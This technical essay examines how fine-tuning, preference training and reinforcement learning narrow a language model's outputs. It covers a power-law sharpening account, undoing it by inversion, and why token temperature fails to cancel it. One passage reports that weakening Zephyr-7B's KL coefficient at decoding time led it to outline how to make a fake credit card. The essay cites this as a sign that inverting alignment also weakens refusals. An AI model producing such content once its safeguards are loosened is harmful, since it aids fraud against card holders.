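Supervised fine-tuning on examples from a narrow source narrows a model's answers, even without any ratings. Karouzos and colleagues compared two lines of Olmo 3 trained with the same sequence of methods on different data. The Think line learned from reasoning traces written by two teacher models. Fine-tuning removed 62% of the base model's embedding-based diversity, and DPO then removed only 4%. The Instruct line, which used examples from more sources, had lost 38% by the end of fine-tuning, and DPO removed another 23%.

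The comparison is imperfect because the Instruct line started from the fine-tuned Think model and regained some diversity from its broader data. Still, if α/β caused most of the narrowing, most of the diversity loss should appear in preference training, but in the Think line nearly all of it came earlier.

*The Price of Format* (2025) found that structured chat templates make the answers of instruction-tuned models significantly less varied in meaning and topic. One plausible reason is that the fine-tuning examples use the template, so the model learns to associate it with a particular style.

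*LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) measures a model's branching factor, the exponential of its average entropy per token, or the effective number of choices at each step. Alignment typically cut the branching factor by a factor of 2 to 5, and at the start of a response it could fall from 12 to 1.2. But a base model's branching factor also dropped quickly when its response began with a short passage in the style of an aligned model. The base model may therefore already contain a narrow "assistant" style that alignment selects.

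Alignment may change the probability of whole styles. Within the assistant style, the odds between two responses might then be the same as in the base model, with γ equal to 1. Comparing only responses in that style could distinguish a change in style probabilities from sharpening.

### Reinforcement of whatever the model already samples

Reinforcement learning can also reduce a model's output diversity on the way to the optimum. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, analyse training in which a program marks each answer right or wrong and there is no KL penalty. Any distribution over correct answers is then optimal, so the sampling process, rather than the objective, determines how the model divides its probability among them.

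At each step the model writes a batch of K answers, and the update raises the probability of the correct ones. A more probable correct answer appears more often in the batch and receives a larger total update, which makes it more common in the next batch. The expected change in the log-odds between two correct answers is proportional to π(y₁) − π(y₂), the difference in their current probabilities. An answer with a probability far below 1/K rarely appears. In batches of eight, a correct answer with 1% probability appears in about one batch in 13, and in the other batches its probability falls relative to the correct answers that do appear.

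This mechanism also favours whatever was likely at the start, but it isn't a power law. If two correct answers start at 40% and 20%, and two others at 4% and 2%, the odds are 2 to 1 in both pairs, so power-law sharpening increases both ratios by the same factor. Under this mechanism, the first pair's log-odds initially move ten times as fast as the second pair's.

Exact ties also behave differently, because training can break them by chance. Lochab and colleagues trained a toy model with three correct answers among its possible outputs. Even when all outputs started out equally likely, chance differences in the early batches grew until one correct answer dominated, and which one could vary between runs. The base model's probabilities would then not predict which answer the aligned model produces most often.

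Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive a similar feedback loop without sampling noise and conclude that collapse is inevitable when a model maximises average reward. The drift in their equation depends on each answer's advantage, which is its reward minus the current average. When all correct answers earn the same reward, their advantage shrinks as wrong answers disappear, so the drift slows and a finite training run may stop well before collapse. A KL penalty also changes the optimum, so that equally rewarded answers keep the same relative odds as in the base model.

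The evidence from Olmo 3 is mixed. Models that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning kept an average of 93% of the base model's diversity across 15 tasks. But on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the reinforcement learning stage of the Instruct line removed diversity equal to 37% of the base model's. Reinforcement learning may reduce diversity most on the kinds of task it rewards, and part of the loss there comes from removing wrong answers.

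Preference training can develop a similar loop when developers collect comparisons between the latest model's responses and then train it again. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) studied this in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, mainly for Identity Preference Optimization, a relative of DPO. They proved that when preferences are sufficiently consistent, drawing more of the comparisons from highly ranked responses widens the gaps between the leading ones. Repeated rounds can end in collapse, and they found similar results when they analyzed DPO.

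Developers sometimes also replace the reference model with the latest version before each round. With fixed rewards, ten such rounds at β = 0.1 change the odds as much as one round at β = 0.01. The sharpening exponent would then be 1 + 10α/β, so even if a single exponent described the final model, calculating it would require knowing the number of rounds as well as α and β.

### A direct test

The obvious test is a regression on a prompt with many equally good one-token answers, such as a request for a random letter. It compares the log-probability of each answer under the base model and the aligned model. Subtracting each model's average over the answers removes the normalising constants, and the slope of a straight line fitted through the origin is then γ. If the power law holds, the points lie close to the line and other prompts give the same slope. Using the same prompt format for both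 models would keep the chat template from affecting the result, and testing a checkpoint from each training stage would show where the slope changes.

Nobody appears to have published this test for preference-tuned text. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment, on chess, in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They pretrained a small language model on human games, fine-tuned it on puzzles with written-out lines of play, then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded correct solutions. At each position, they regressed the later model's centred log-probabilities for the legal moves on the earlier model's.

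| Change | Slope, all positions | R² | Middle half of slopes by position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining to fine-tuning | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.47–0.76 |
| Fine-tuning to 50 steps of reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.89–1.16 |
| Fine-tuning to 750 steps | 1.13 | 0.56 | 0.99–1.38 |

Reinforcement learning sharpened the model on average, but a single slope explained only 56% of the variance after 750 steps, and the fit got worse with more training. Fine-tuning flattened the distribution instead. Shen and colleagues also fitted the exponent by minimising KL divergence, which gives more weight to likely moves. This raised the overall estimate after 750 steps to 1.35, with the middle half of positions between 1.14 and 2.81.

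Each puzzle in this experiment has one best move, so the moves were not tied, and the reward came from the solution instead of raters. Under the sharpening formula, differences in quality also produce departures from a straight line. On hard puzzles, for instance, training sometimes promoted a correct move that had started below 5%. The chess result therefore rules out uniform sharpening as a full description of that training run, but it leaves open whether tied responses follow a power law after preference training. OLMo-2 has public checkpoints for every stage, which could be used to test this. For one-token answers, the test would take a single pass through each model per prompt.

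## What it would mean to undo the sharpening

Zhang and colleagues note that among tied responses the sharpening "behaves like temperature scaling". If the formula holds and one value of γ describes a model, we can therefore restore the base proportions of those responses by raising the aligned model's probabilities to the power 1/γ and rescaling. Whether the same correction suits responses that aren't tied depends on what we want to recover.

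Korbak and colleagues separate two problems in aligning a model: choosing the distribution it should have, and finding a way to sample from it. Here there are three candidates for the choice, each rescaled to sum to one:

- The *base distribution*, π_b(y).
- The *unbiased distribution*, π_b(y) · exp(r_true(y)/β), which training would have produced if raters had no typicality bias.
- The *inverted distribution*, π_a(y)^(1/γ), which comes from cancelling the exponent exactly.

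### Cancelling the exponent

The power 1/γ applies to everything in the formula for π_a, including the reward:

[π_b(y)^γ · exp(r_true(y)/β)]^(1/γ) = π_b(y) · exp(r_true(y)/(βγ))

Since γ = 1 + α/β, the product βγ is just α + β, so

π_a(y)^(1/γ) ∝ π_b(y) · exp(r_true(y)/(α + β))

Undoing the sharpening gives the distribution that training would have produced with an unbiased reward and a KL coefficient of α + β instead of β. It removes the typicality bias, but also weakens the pull towards quality by a factor of γ.

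Suppose a prompt has three good responses, A, B and C, each with a true quality of 0, and one bad response, D, with a true quality of −0.5. With γ = 3 and β = 0.1, α is 0.2.

| Response | Base | Aligned | Inverted | Unbiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (good) | 40% | 87.5% | 52.9% | 57.0% |
| B (good) | 20% | 10.9% | 26.4% | 28.5% |
| C (good) | 10% | 1.4% | 13.2% | 14.2% |
| D (bad) | 30% | 0.2% | 7.5% | 0.3% |

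The good responses are in the ratio 4 to 2 to 1 in every column except the aligned one, so all three candidates undo the sharpening among tied responses. They differ in how often D, the bad response, appears. Unbiased training divides the base odds of D against A by 148, whereas the inverted distribution divides them by 5.3. Inverting the aligned model therefore makes D about 30 times as common as it was.

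The problem gets worse as the sharpening gets stronger. If α were large enough to make γ equal to 10, D would have 21% of the inverted distribution, most of the way back to its base share. So inversion costs the most quality in exactly the models that most need it. (Raising the token temperature doesn't even reach the inverted distribution, because it rescales at every token instead of once per response.)

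*Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) includes an example of what a weaker pull towards quality can do. Its method imitates a change in the KL coefficient after training by combining the aligned model with the reference model used in the KL penalty. Liu, Guo and colleagues asked Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, how to make a fake credit card. At the normal setting, the response advised strongly against it. At a setting equivalent to six times the KL coefficient, the response included a statement that the model did not condone crime, followed by a general overview of how to make one. Inverting a γ of 6 would reduce the pull of true quality by the same factor. This is one prompt chosen as an illustration, but preference training also adds refusals, and inversion weakens them too.

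Retraining with a larger KL coefficient is not a substitute for inversion. Liu and colleagues proved that changing the coefficient from β to β/λ gives a distribution proportional to π_a^λ · π_ref^(1−λ), where π_ref is the reference model. If that is the base model, the formula becomes

π_b(y)^(1 + λα/β) · exp(λ · r_true(y)/β)

The exponent on π_b stays above 1 for any positive λ because the biased reward is still there. Raising the coefficient to 0.3 in the example gives A 65%, B 21%, C 6% and D 8%. The bad response is about as common as in the inverted distribution, but A is still ten times as common as C.

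### Removing only the bias

Getting to the unbiased distribution means dividing out the extra powers of π_b and leaving the reward alone:

π_a(y) / π_b(y)^(γ−1) ∝ π_b(y) · exp(r_true(y)/β)

With γ = 3, this divides each aligned probability by the square of the base probability. The calculation needs the base model, because no transformation of π_a alone can recover the unbiased distribution. Suppose response X has a base probability of 0.2 and a quality of 0, while response Y has a base probability of 0.4 and a quality of −0.21. The aligned model gives them the same probability, because Y's typicality makes up for its lower quality. Anything calculated from π_a alone would also give them equal probabilities, but the unbiased distribution makes X four times as likely as Y.

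With both models available, one can in principle choose any strength of pull towards quality without the bias:

π_a(y)^u · π_b(y)^(1−uγ) ∝ π_b(y) · exp(u · r_true(y)/β)

Setting u to 0 gives the base distribution and setting it to 1 gives the unbiased one. At u = 1/γ, the exponent on the separate π_b factor is zero, so the inverted distribution does not require the base model.

Division is also more sensitive to a wrong estimate of γ. If γ is 3 and someone assumes it is 5, inversion flattens the good responses too much but keeps them in order. Division leaves π_b with an exponent of −1, so C becomes the most common response at 57% and A falls to 14%. Long responses can differ by tens of nats in base probability, so the same mistake there would strongly favour text that is very unlikely under the base model, unless the reward rules it out. This is a serious practical drawback because estimates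 of γ are so uncertain.

Both operations also depend on which model the penalty used. If it was the fine-tuned model π_s, dividing by π_b^(γ−1) gives π_s(y) · exp(r_true(y)/β), which keeps everything that fine-tuning taught. Inversion instead gives

π_s(y)^(1/γ) · π_b(y)^(1−1/γ) · exp(r_true(y)/(α + β))

At γ = 3, only a third of fine-tuning's change to the log-odds remains. This could be a substantial loss, since much of a model's ability to follow instructions comes from fine-tuning.

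Even the unbiased distribution need not be varied. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues more generally that common training settings specify a concentrated target. In the example, suppose A were better than B and C by 0.2, so that unbiased raters would choose it only 55% of the time. The unbiased distribution would then give A 91%, more than the typicality bias gave it when all three were tied.

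### Whether the lost variety was worth having

Zhang and colleagues treat the base model's diversity as the target. In their poem-writing test, a Llama 3.1 70B base model had a diversity score of 45.4%. A model trained from it scored 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO. Exactly reversing DPO would therefore recover less than a third of the loss. More importantly, the base score is a sensible goal only if the base model's extra variety consists of poems someone would want.

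Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that most of the lost variety was not worth keeping. They compared Llama 2 7B with its chat version on open-ended questions, including 434 on disputed topics such as whether dinosaurs were on Noah's ark. For each chat response they drew five base responses, and GPT-4 rated each base response for helpfulness and for how much of its content the chat response covered. Base responses with a lot of content that the chat response lacked were usually unhelpful.

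The chat model also presented both sides of the disputed questions more often than the base model, which mostly answered yes or no. Lake and colleagues describe this as a move from distributional pluralism, in which different samples express different views, to Overton pluralism, in which one response covers the range of reasonable views. In terms of the formula, this looks more like a gain in quality than a sharpening of tied responses, and restoring the base distribution would bring the one-sided answers back.

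Their evidence is good for questions whose answers can be combined into one response. It is much weaker for requests for one joke or one story, which a model can't satisfy by merging five of them. The chat responses to the disputed questions were also about eleven times as long as the base ones, so they could more easily cover what a base response contained.

Other researchers have since found that some of the lost variety was useful. Liu inspected the base model's answers to the TruthfulQA questions and reports that they were factually meaningful rather than random text. That is a fairly low standard, since a meaningful answer can still be wrong.

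Karouzos and colleagues replied to Lake and colleagues more directly, using six tasks with checkable answers. They measured how much diversity fell among all answers, then how much of that fall remained when they counted only correct ones. The share that remained was 83% on IFEval, 57–64% on maths, 38% on the programming problems in MBPP and under 10% on those in HumanEval. So whether the lost variety was mostly correct alternatives or mostly mistakes depended on the task.

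Even meaningful variety in a model's answers can be less useful than reliability. On GSM8K, the Olmo 3 base model got 56% of problems right, and taking the most common of 16 answers raised its accuracy by 24 points, to about 80%. The Think model was already right 93% of the time, and the same vote added only 0.4 points because its answers were nearly all alike.

Stories have no correct answers to filter by. In story writing, the final Olmo 3 models had 63% less embedding-based diversity than the base model, yet an AI judge preferred their stories in more than 97% of comparisons. This is a strong argument against aiming for the base distribution in fiction, but it doesn't support keeping the aligned one, because the judge compared stories in pairs, and a reader who asks for ten stories may mind that they are all alike.

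Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, tried to measure diversity and quality together. They gave models 108 open-ended programming tasks and counted two programs as different only if they gave different outputs on the same test inputs. Programs that crashed or returned nothing did not count toward diversity. Preference-tuned models scored higher than base and fine-tuned ones because they wrote many more working programs, which outweighed the lower variety among those programs. The researchers found the same advantage in creative writing, where an AI judge rated quality and similarity.

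This result is compatible with strong sharpening. A simple version of the measure is the chance that two samples are both good and different from each other. In the four-response example, it is 28% for the base distribution and 22% for the aligned one. If the base model gave D 65% instead, with the good responses still at 4 to 2 to 1, the base distribution would score 7% and the aligned one 15%. But with the original numbers, the inverted distribution scores 49% and the unbiased one 57%. An aligned model that produces more useful variety than its base model may therefore still have more to recover.

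Measured diversity also depends on which differences count. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) counts only differences that are relevant to the task. By that measure, preference training of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did not collapse diversity and sometimes increased it. But the model was already instruction-tuned, so the experiment doesn't measure how much diversity that earlier tuning removed.

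Possible noise in the preference data is another reason to be careful about weakening the pull towards quality. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagree 37% of the time in HH-RLHF, the preference dataset they trained on, and that much of this is thought to be random error. If so, a sharp distribution is useful because it filters out mistakes, as a majority vote would. In the example, unbiased raters would choose D over A 38% of the time. If those choices are errors, D should almost never appear, and the unbiased distribution is the right one. But if 38% of people really do prefer D, it is a mistake to call it bad, and cutting it to 0.3% disregards the preference of a large minority. The reward is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from the formula which one is true.

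### Simulating people

Researchers who use language models to simulate survey respondents want the distribution of answers that people would give. The base distribution may not match it, even though it comes from text that people wrote. People who write online are not a random sample of the public, and how often a view appears in text is not the same as how many people hold it.

*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 59 economic questions from a Pew Research Center survey. Three pairs of base and post-trained models played individual respondents in an interview, and another model sorted their free-text replies into the survey's answer categories. The base models' average total variation distance from the real results was 0.25 to 0.27, compared with 0.37 to 0.46 for the post-trained models, even at a temperature of 1.5.

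The base models were clearly better, but giving every answer the same probability scored 0.27. The base models beat this uniform baseline in only 11 of 21 comparisons, covering three models and seven population groups. On a measure that gives credit for choosing a neighbouring answer on an ordered scale, they beat it in 20 of 21. They also made political, income and religious groups look more alike than they are, with differences about 70% as large as the real ones. The post-trained models exaggerated these differences roughly twofold.

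*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) found a similar limit across 20 datasets of human choices and opinions. A model scores 100 if it matches the human distribution and 0 if it does no better than an even spread. The best base model scored 15.9, and the best model overall, the instruction-tuned Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. The comparison isn't entirely fair to base models, because the researchers read the base models' token probabilities but asked the tuned models to state a distribution.

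Whether the base or the instruction-tuned model did better depended on how much people disagreed. Across 13 pairs of models, tuning raised scores by as much as 40 points on questions where most people gave the same answer, and the benefit shrank steadily as opinion became more divided. It disappeared when the human answers reached about 80% of maximum entropy, and beyond that tuning made the simulation worse. Hu and colleagues estimate that tuning lowered scores by 1.74 points by narrowing the models' distributions and raised them by 6.46 points in other ways, probably through better instruction following. Going back to the base model would recover the 1.74 points but lose the 6.46.

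## Why token temperature cannot cancel the exponent

Suppose the sharpening account holds exactly, so that all responses to a prompt are tied and the aligned model gives each response y probability π_b(y)^γ / Z. A whole-response temperature of γ, which raises each complete response's probability to the power 1/γ and rescales once, would then recover π_b. But a real model's temperature setting acts on individual tokens, and setting it to T = γ does not recover π_b.

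Changing the token temperature is not equivalent to raising a whole response's probability to a power, as Karan and Du (2025) prove in *Reasoning with Sampling* (Proposition 1). They call the equivalence a common misconception. It seems plausible because a response's probability is the product of its token probabilities, and raising a product to a power is the same as raising each factor to that power. Karan and Du wanted to sharpen a base model by lowering its temperature, but the two operations also differ when the temperature is raised.

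### One rescaling or many

Token temperature rescales at every step, so over a response of L tokens it gives y the probability

π_a(y)^(1/T) / (c₁ · c₂ · … · c_L)

where c_t is the sum of π_a(v | text so far)^(1/T) over every token v in the vocabulary. At T = γ the numerator is proportional to π_b(y), as it should be, so the error comes entirely from the denominator. Whole-response temperature divides every response by the same constant, a contrast that *Power-SMC* (2026) also draws. Token temperature divides each response by its own series of constants, which depend on the text along the way.

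When T is above 1, c_t equals 1 if only one token can come next, and it grows as more tokens become plausible. With ten equally likely tokens and T = 2, c_t is 10 · √0.1, or about 3.2. Token temperature therefore penalises a response at every point where more than one token was plausible.

Shih, Sadigh and Ermon (2023), in *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling*, call token temperature "myopic" and give an example with three actions. A model answers "tap cabinet", "tap door" or "close door" with probability 30% each, and gives irrelevant answers the other 10% of the time. If this is the base model and the irrelevant answers are treated as a single one-word response, sharpening with γ = 2 leaves the three actions equal at 32.1% each. Setting T = 2 should return them to 30% each, but it gives the two "tap" answers 25.7% each and "close door" 36.4%. The "tap" answers lose probability because "tap"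 leaves a choice between two objects, while "close" determines the whole answer. If the model named the object first, "tap cabinet" would gain instead, so the imbalance depends only on the order in which the model writes the words.

### The error at the first token

The size of this penalty has an exact formula. Let s be the first token of a response and z the rest of it, so that the base probability is π_b(s) · π_b(z | s). The aligned model's probability of starting with s is the sum over all responses that start that way:

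π_a(s) ∝ Σ_z [π_b(s) · π_b(z | s)]^γ = π_b(s)^γ · Σ_z π_b(z | s)^γ

The last sum equals 1 if s has only one possible continuation, and it gets smaller as the base model spreads its probability over more of them. The *Rényi entropy* of order γ puts this on a logarithmic scale:

H_γ(s) = (1/(1 − γ)) · log Σ_z π_b(z | s)^γ

For N equally likely continuations it equals log N, the same as ordinary entropy. When the continuations are not equally likely, orders above 1 give more weight to the likely ones, and as γ approaches 1 the formula turns into ordinary entropy. Solving for the sum gives exp(−(γ − 1) · H_γ(s)), so

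π_a(s) ∝ π_b(s)^γ · exp(−(γ − 1) · H_γ(s))

Token temperature T = γ raises this to the power 1/γ. The sampler therefore draws the first token in proportion to

π_b(s) · exp(−(1 − 1/γ) · H_γ(s))

Setting T = γ restores the base probability, but multiplied by a factor that suppresses openings that lead to many different continuations. The same calculation applies at each later position, with the text so far treated as part of the prompt. At the last token, no continuation remains, so H_γ is zero and T = γ restores the base model's probabilities exactly.

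Tomihari and Sato proved the corresponding result for sharpening in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Proposition 1). They compared the odds between two tokens, s₁ and s₂, when the exponent γ acts on whole responses and when it acts on each token. The response-level odds equal the token-level odds multiplied by exp((1 − γ) · (H_γ(s₁) − H_γ(s₂))). The token-level odds are the base odds raised to the power γ, so this product gives the aligned model's odds. Raising those odds to the power 1/γ gives the formula for T = γ.

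Correcting the error at each step would require information about every possible continuation. *Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov et al., 2026) shows that the exact next-token rule for a sharpened distribution is the token-temperature rule multiplied by a factor that depends on each token's continuations. The paper assumes an exponent above 1, but the algebra also works for 1/γ, where the factor is Σ_z π_a(z | s)^(1/γ), summed over continuations z. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 20 tokens left to write, that sum has 10¹⁰⁰ terms. Algorithms that sample by whole-response probability have to estimate the sum or avoid computing it.

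### Two openings

Suppose a base model opens a response with either A or B, each with probability 0.5. A has a single continuation and B has 100 equally likely ones, so each response that starts with B has a base probability of 0.005. With γ = 2, the squared probabilities add up to 0.25 for A and 100 · 0.005² = 0.0025 for B. When these totals are rescaled to sum to 1, the aligned model opens with A 99% of the time.

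Setting T = 2 takes the square roots of 0.990 and 0.010 and rescales them to sum to 1, which gives 0.909 and 0.091. The formula gives the same result. H₂ is 0 after A and log 100 after B, so the extra factor for B is exp(−½ · log 100) = 0.1, which matches the ratio of 0.091 to 0.909.

| Distribution | A | B | Effective number of responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 50% | 50% | 20 |
| Aligned, γ = 2 | 99.0% | 1.0% | 1.1 |
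| Token temperature 2 | 90.9% | 9.1% | 2.1 |
| Token temperature 10 | 61.3% | 38.7% | 11.6 |
| Whole-response temperature 2 | 50% | 50% | 20 |

The whole-response calculation takes the square root of each response's probability, then adds the roots. For B, that is 100 · √0.000099 = 0.995, the same as for A. Token temperature adds the 100 probabilities first, then takes the root of the total, giving 0.0995. Karan and Du describe the same difference for sharpening, as a sum of exponents against an exponent of sums. They note that whole-response sharpening favours tokens with a few likely futures over tokens with many unlikely ones. That may help with reasoning, where they want the model to commit to a promising path, but it is bad for variety.

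No finite temperature restores the even split, because the odds of A over B are 100^(1/T) to 1, which is always above 1 to 1. A very high temperature gets close in this example only because there are no other tokens to sample. Suppose 1,000 nonsense tokens could also start the response, each with a single continuation and a base probability of one in a million, for a total of 0.1%. At T = 2 they would be sampled about 0.2% of the time, but at T = 10 they would be sampled 98% of the time.

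Sharpening can even reverse which opening is more common. If the base model chose B 80% of the time, the aligned model would still choose A 86% of the time, and T = 2 would reduce that only to 71%. Since temperature never changes the ranking of tokens, no setting would make B the more common opening again.

Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) proved in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* that for some distributions, no set of token temperatures can reproduce a whole-response temperature, even if the temperature varies by position. Their example also has two equally likely openings, one followed by an uneven choice and the other by an even one. Every token temperature leaves the openings equally likely, whereas a whole-response temperature of 0.5 gives them probabilities of 57.6% and 42.4%. Restoring the even split would require an infinite temperature at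 the first token.

The error can also be much larger than in the table. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points*, proved that token-level and whole-response sharpening can give almost completely different distributions, even for two-token strings. Their proof uses one opening with a single continuation and another with N equally likely ones, and the same construction also applies to raising the temperature. Suppose the base model opens with A 1% of the time and B 99% of the time, where A has a single continuation and B has 100 million equally likely ones (eight tokens with ten options each). With γ = 2, setting T = 2 makes the sharpened model open with A 99% of the time.

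Raising the token temperature can reduce variety. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, note that raising the whole-response temperature never lowers the entropy of the responses, but they found a toy model in which raising the token temperature lowers it. The model writes two tokens, each 0 or 1. The first is a 1 with probability 51%. After a 1, the second token is a 1 with probability 51%, but after a 0 it is a 1 only 1% of the time. Raising the token temperature from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers the entropy of the pair from 1.077 to 1.053 nats, because it makes the first token more likely to be 0, after which the second is almost always 0.

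The drop is small, and Mattei and Loureiro leave open whether it matters in real models. But it can also occur at temperatures above 1. If a model's distribution at temperature 1 were the one this toy model has at 0.1, raising the temperature from 1 to 5 would produce the same drop.

### Stories and arguments

In a story, the tokens that matter most for variety often come early, when the model still has nearly everything left to write. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, describe a story that begins "Billy woke up in a", where the next word could be "hotel" or "spaceship". They call this a forking token because replacing it with another likely token leads to a very different text. They resampled answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 at each position on seven tasks and found many forking tokens, some as minor as a punctuation mark. In one answer to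 a factual question, the correct name stayed the most likely outcome until the 34th token, when the model switched to a wrong one.

Arguments work similarly. Zhou and colleagues point out that a model may choose early on between proof by induction and proof by contradiction, and that most of the later tokens carry out that choice.

Small differences in how open-ended the continuations are can add up over a long text. Suppose the base model chooses the hotel and the spaceship equally often, and spaceship stories have 0.1 nats more Rényi entropy per token, or 10 nats over 100 tokens. With γ = 2, the aligned model would write about one spaceship story in 22,000. Setting T = 2 would raise this to about one in 150, still well short of the base model's one in two.

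A weaker exponent reduces diversity less, but temperature also restores less of what is lost. When two openings start out equally likely, setting T = γ only divides the log-odds between them by γ, which has little effect if γ is close to 1. If the reward depends on average log-probability per token, the HelpSteer estimate of α gives a γ of about 1.06 for 100-token stories at β = 0.1. The aligned model would then choose the spaceship 36% of the time, and setting T = γ would raise this to 37%.

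Measurements from a real model suggest that gaps of several nats are plausible. *Free Lunch Uncertainty* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Heidari Sorkhehdizaj and colleagues, 2026) estimated the order-4 Rényi entropy of complete responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in maths, on 500 problems across five difficulty levels. The average rose from 12.8 nats at the easiest level to 32.6 at the hardest. These are totals for whole problems, not differences between openings, and estimates of this kind tend to be too high. But at γ = 4, even a gap of 3.3 nats between two openings, a tenth of the average at the hardest level, would leave their odds wrong by a factor of about 12 after setting T = 4.

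Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues also prove bounds on this penalty. Let m be the base probability of the likeliest continuation of s. The sum Σ_z π_b(z | s)^γ is at least m^γ and at most m^(γ−1), so the extra factor at T = γ lies between m and m^(1−1/γ). As γ grows, both limits approach m, and the sampler chooses openings almost in proportion to π_b(s) · m, the base probability of the likeliest response that starts with s. With strong sharpening, the chance of getting the spaceship at T = γ therefore depends almost entirely on the base probability of its likeliest story, however many others the base model could write.

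*LLM Probability Concentration* suggests one alternative to sharpening, that alignment uses openings such as "Sure" to select a narrow style from the base model. A power law would do the same, because its entropy factor exp(−(γ − 1) · H_γ(s)) favours openings with predictable continuations. A shift towards an assistant style is therefore not evidence against sharpening.

### When the two temperatures agree

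Token temperature and whole-response temperature give the same result if, at every position, all possible next tokens lead to continuations with the same Rényi entropy. The extra factor is then the same for every token and cancels when the sampler normalizes the probabilities.

One-token answers meet this condition because nothing follows them. If a model answers a request for a coin flip with only "heads" or "tails", and the power law holds, setting T = γ restores the base model's proportions exactly. This fails if the model often adds a comment after one answer but not the other.

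Token temperature can also cancel the exponent for some longer answers. When generating a random three-digit code, for example, the base model might choose each digit independently. The power law then sharpens each digit's distribution separately, so setting T = γ cancels the exponent at every step. This rarely holds in ordinary prose, where early words affect which words can plausibly follow.

For the first token of a longer answer, the aligned log-odds depend on differences in entropy as well as on γ, so the points could scatter widely even if the power law were exact. This is another reason to use one-token answers when testing whether a single exponent fits a model. For the same reason, a temperature that exactly restores coin flips may still leave the same model's stories far from their base proportions.

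## What happens when the temperature is raised

### Multiple-choice questions

A higher temperature should work best on multiple-choice questions, because the answer is a single letter and nothing follows it. Researchers usually test this by measuring calibration. A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives 70% probability are right about 70% of the time. Mattei and Loureiro note that language models are fairly well calibrated after pretraining, but that reinforcement learning can spoil this.

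Sharpening would distort the model's calibration in a predictable way. Suppose a base model gives four options probabilities of 60%, 25%, 10% and 5%, and its first choice on such questions is right 60% of the time. With γ = 2.5, the aligned model gives the first option a probability of 89%, although that option is still right only 60% of the time. Setting T = 2.5 brings the probability back to 60%.

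In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested a model trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless, and found that its probabilities were badly miscalibrated. Using a temperature of 2.5 for every evaluation largely fixed this on several independent tasks. They also point to earlier tests of gender bias, in which RLHF models scored much like a base model sampled at a lower temperature.

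This is some of the best evidence for a single exponent, but calibration is a loose test. It compares confidence with accuracy over many questions, so an exponent that varied from question to question could still average about 2.5. Kadavath and colleagues also warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature can't correct.

Newer models still benefit from the same correction. *Releasing the Inner Jev* (2026) fits a separate temperature to each type of question, which raised the benchmark scores of two overconfident Gemma 4 models by 6.7 points for the 31-billion-parameter model and 10 points for the 12-billion-parameter model. But temperatures fitted on one set of questions did not always transfer well to the benchmark, so the developers replaced any fitted value below 1 with 1. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) warns that a high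 temperature can also overcorrect, leaving a model systematically underconfident.

Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, tested more directly whether one temperature suits every question, using Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a small aligned model, and 1,506 multiple-choice opinion questions from Pew surveys. Jo measured the Wasserstein distance between the model's answers and people's, which depends on how much probability would have to move, and how far along the answer scale, to make the two distributions match.

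| Temperature | Mean distance from human answers |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.22 |
| One best value for all questions | 0.17 |
| Best value for each question | 0.11 |

One shared temperature gave less than half the improvement of separate temperatures for each question. Jo chose each separate temperature using the human answers to that question, so the larger improvement is an upper limit that the method couldn't reach in practice. Even with separate temperatures, half of the original distance remained. Temperature doesn't change the order of the options, so it can't help much when the model's most likely answer is not the most popular one among people. The target was also human opinion, which may differ from what the base model would have answered.

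Raising the temperature also doesn't change how confident a model sounds. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that even at the maximum temperature, models still preferred expressions of certainty to those of doubt. In the same study, an open reward model scored confident phrases 0.82 on average and doubtful ones −1.86. If the two were equally likely under the starting model, training on this reward at β = 0.1 would produce log-odds of about 27 nats in favor of the confident phrase. A temperature of 2 would halve that, leaving odds of more than 600,000 to 1. The models in the study were not necessarily trained on this reward, so the figures only illustrate how large such a preference can become.

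### Unlikely tokens

Setting T = γ leaves an entropy error, and longer answers add a practical problem. At any given point, tens of thousands of tokens in the vocabulary make no sense, and a higher temperature makes all of them more likely.

Suppose 50,000 junk tokens share a probability of 0.0001, or two in a billion each, and one sensible token has the rest. Taking the square root of each probability gives each junk token a weight of about 0.000045. Together, the junk tokens then have a weight of about 2.2, more than twice that of the sensible token.

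| Temperature | Junk per step | At least one junk token in 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 2% |
| 1.2 | 0.3% | 43% |
| 1.5 | 7% | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 69% | over 99.9% |

Junk tokens get a smaller share of the probability when several sensible tokens could come next, because the combined weight of the sensible tokens also grows. With ten equally likely sensible tokens, the junk share at T = 2 is 41%, compared with 69% when there is only one, but that is still far too much for readable text. A single junk token can also harm the text that follows, since the model has to continue from it.

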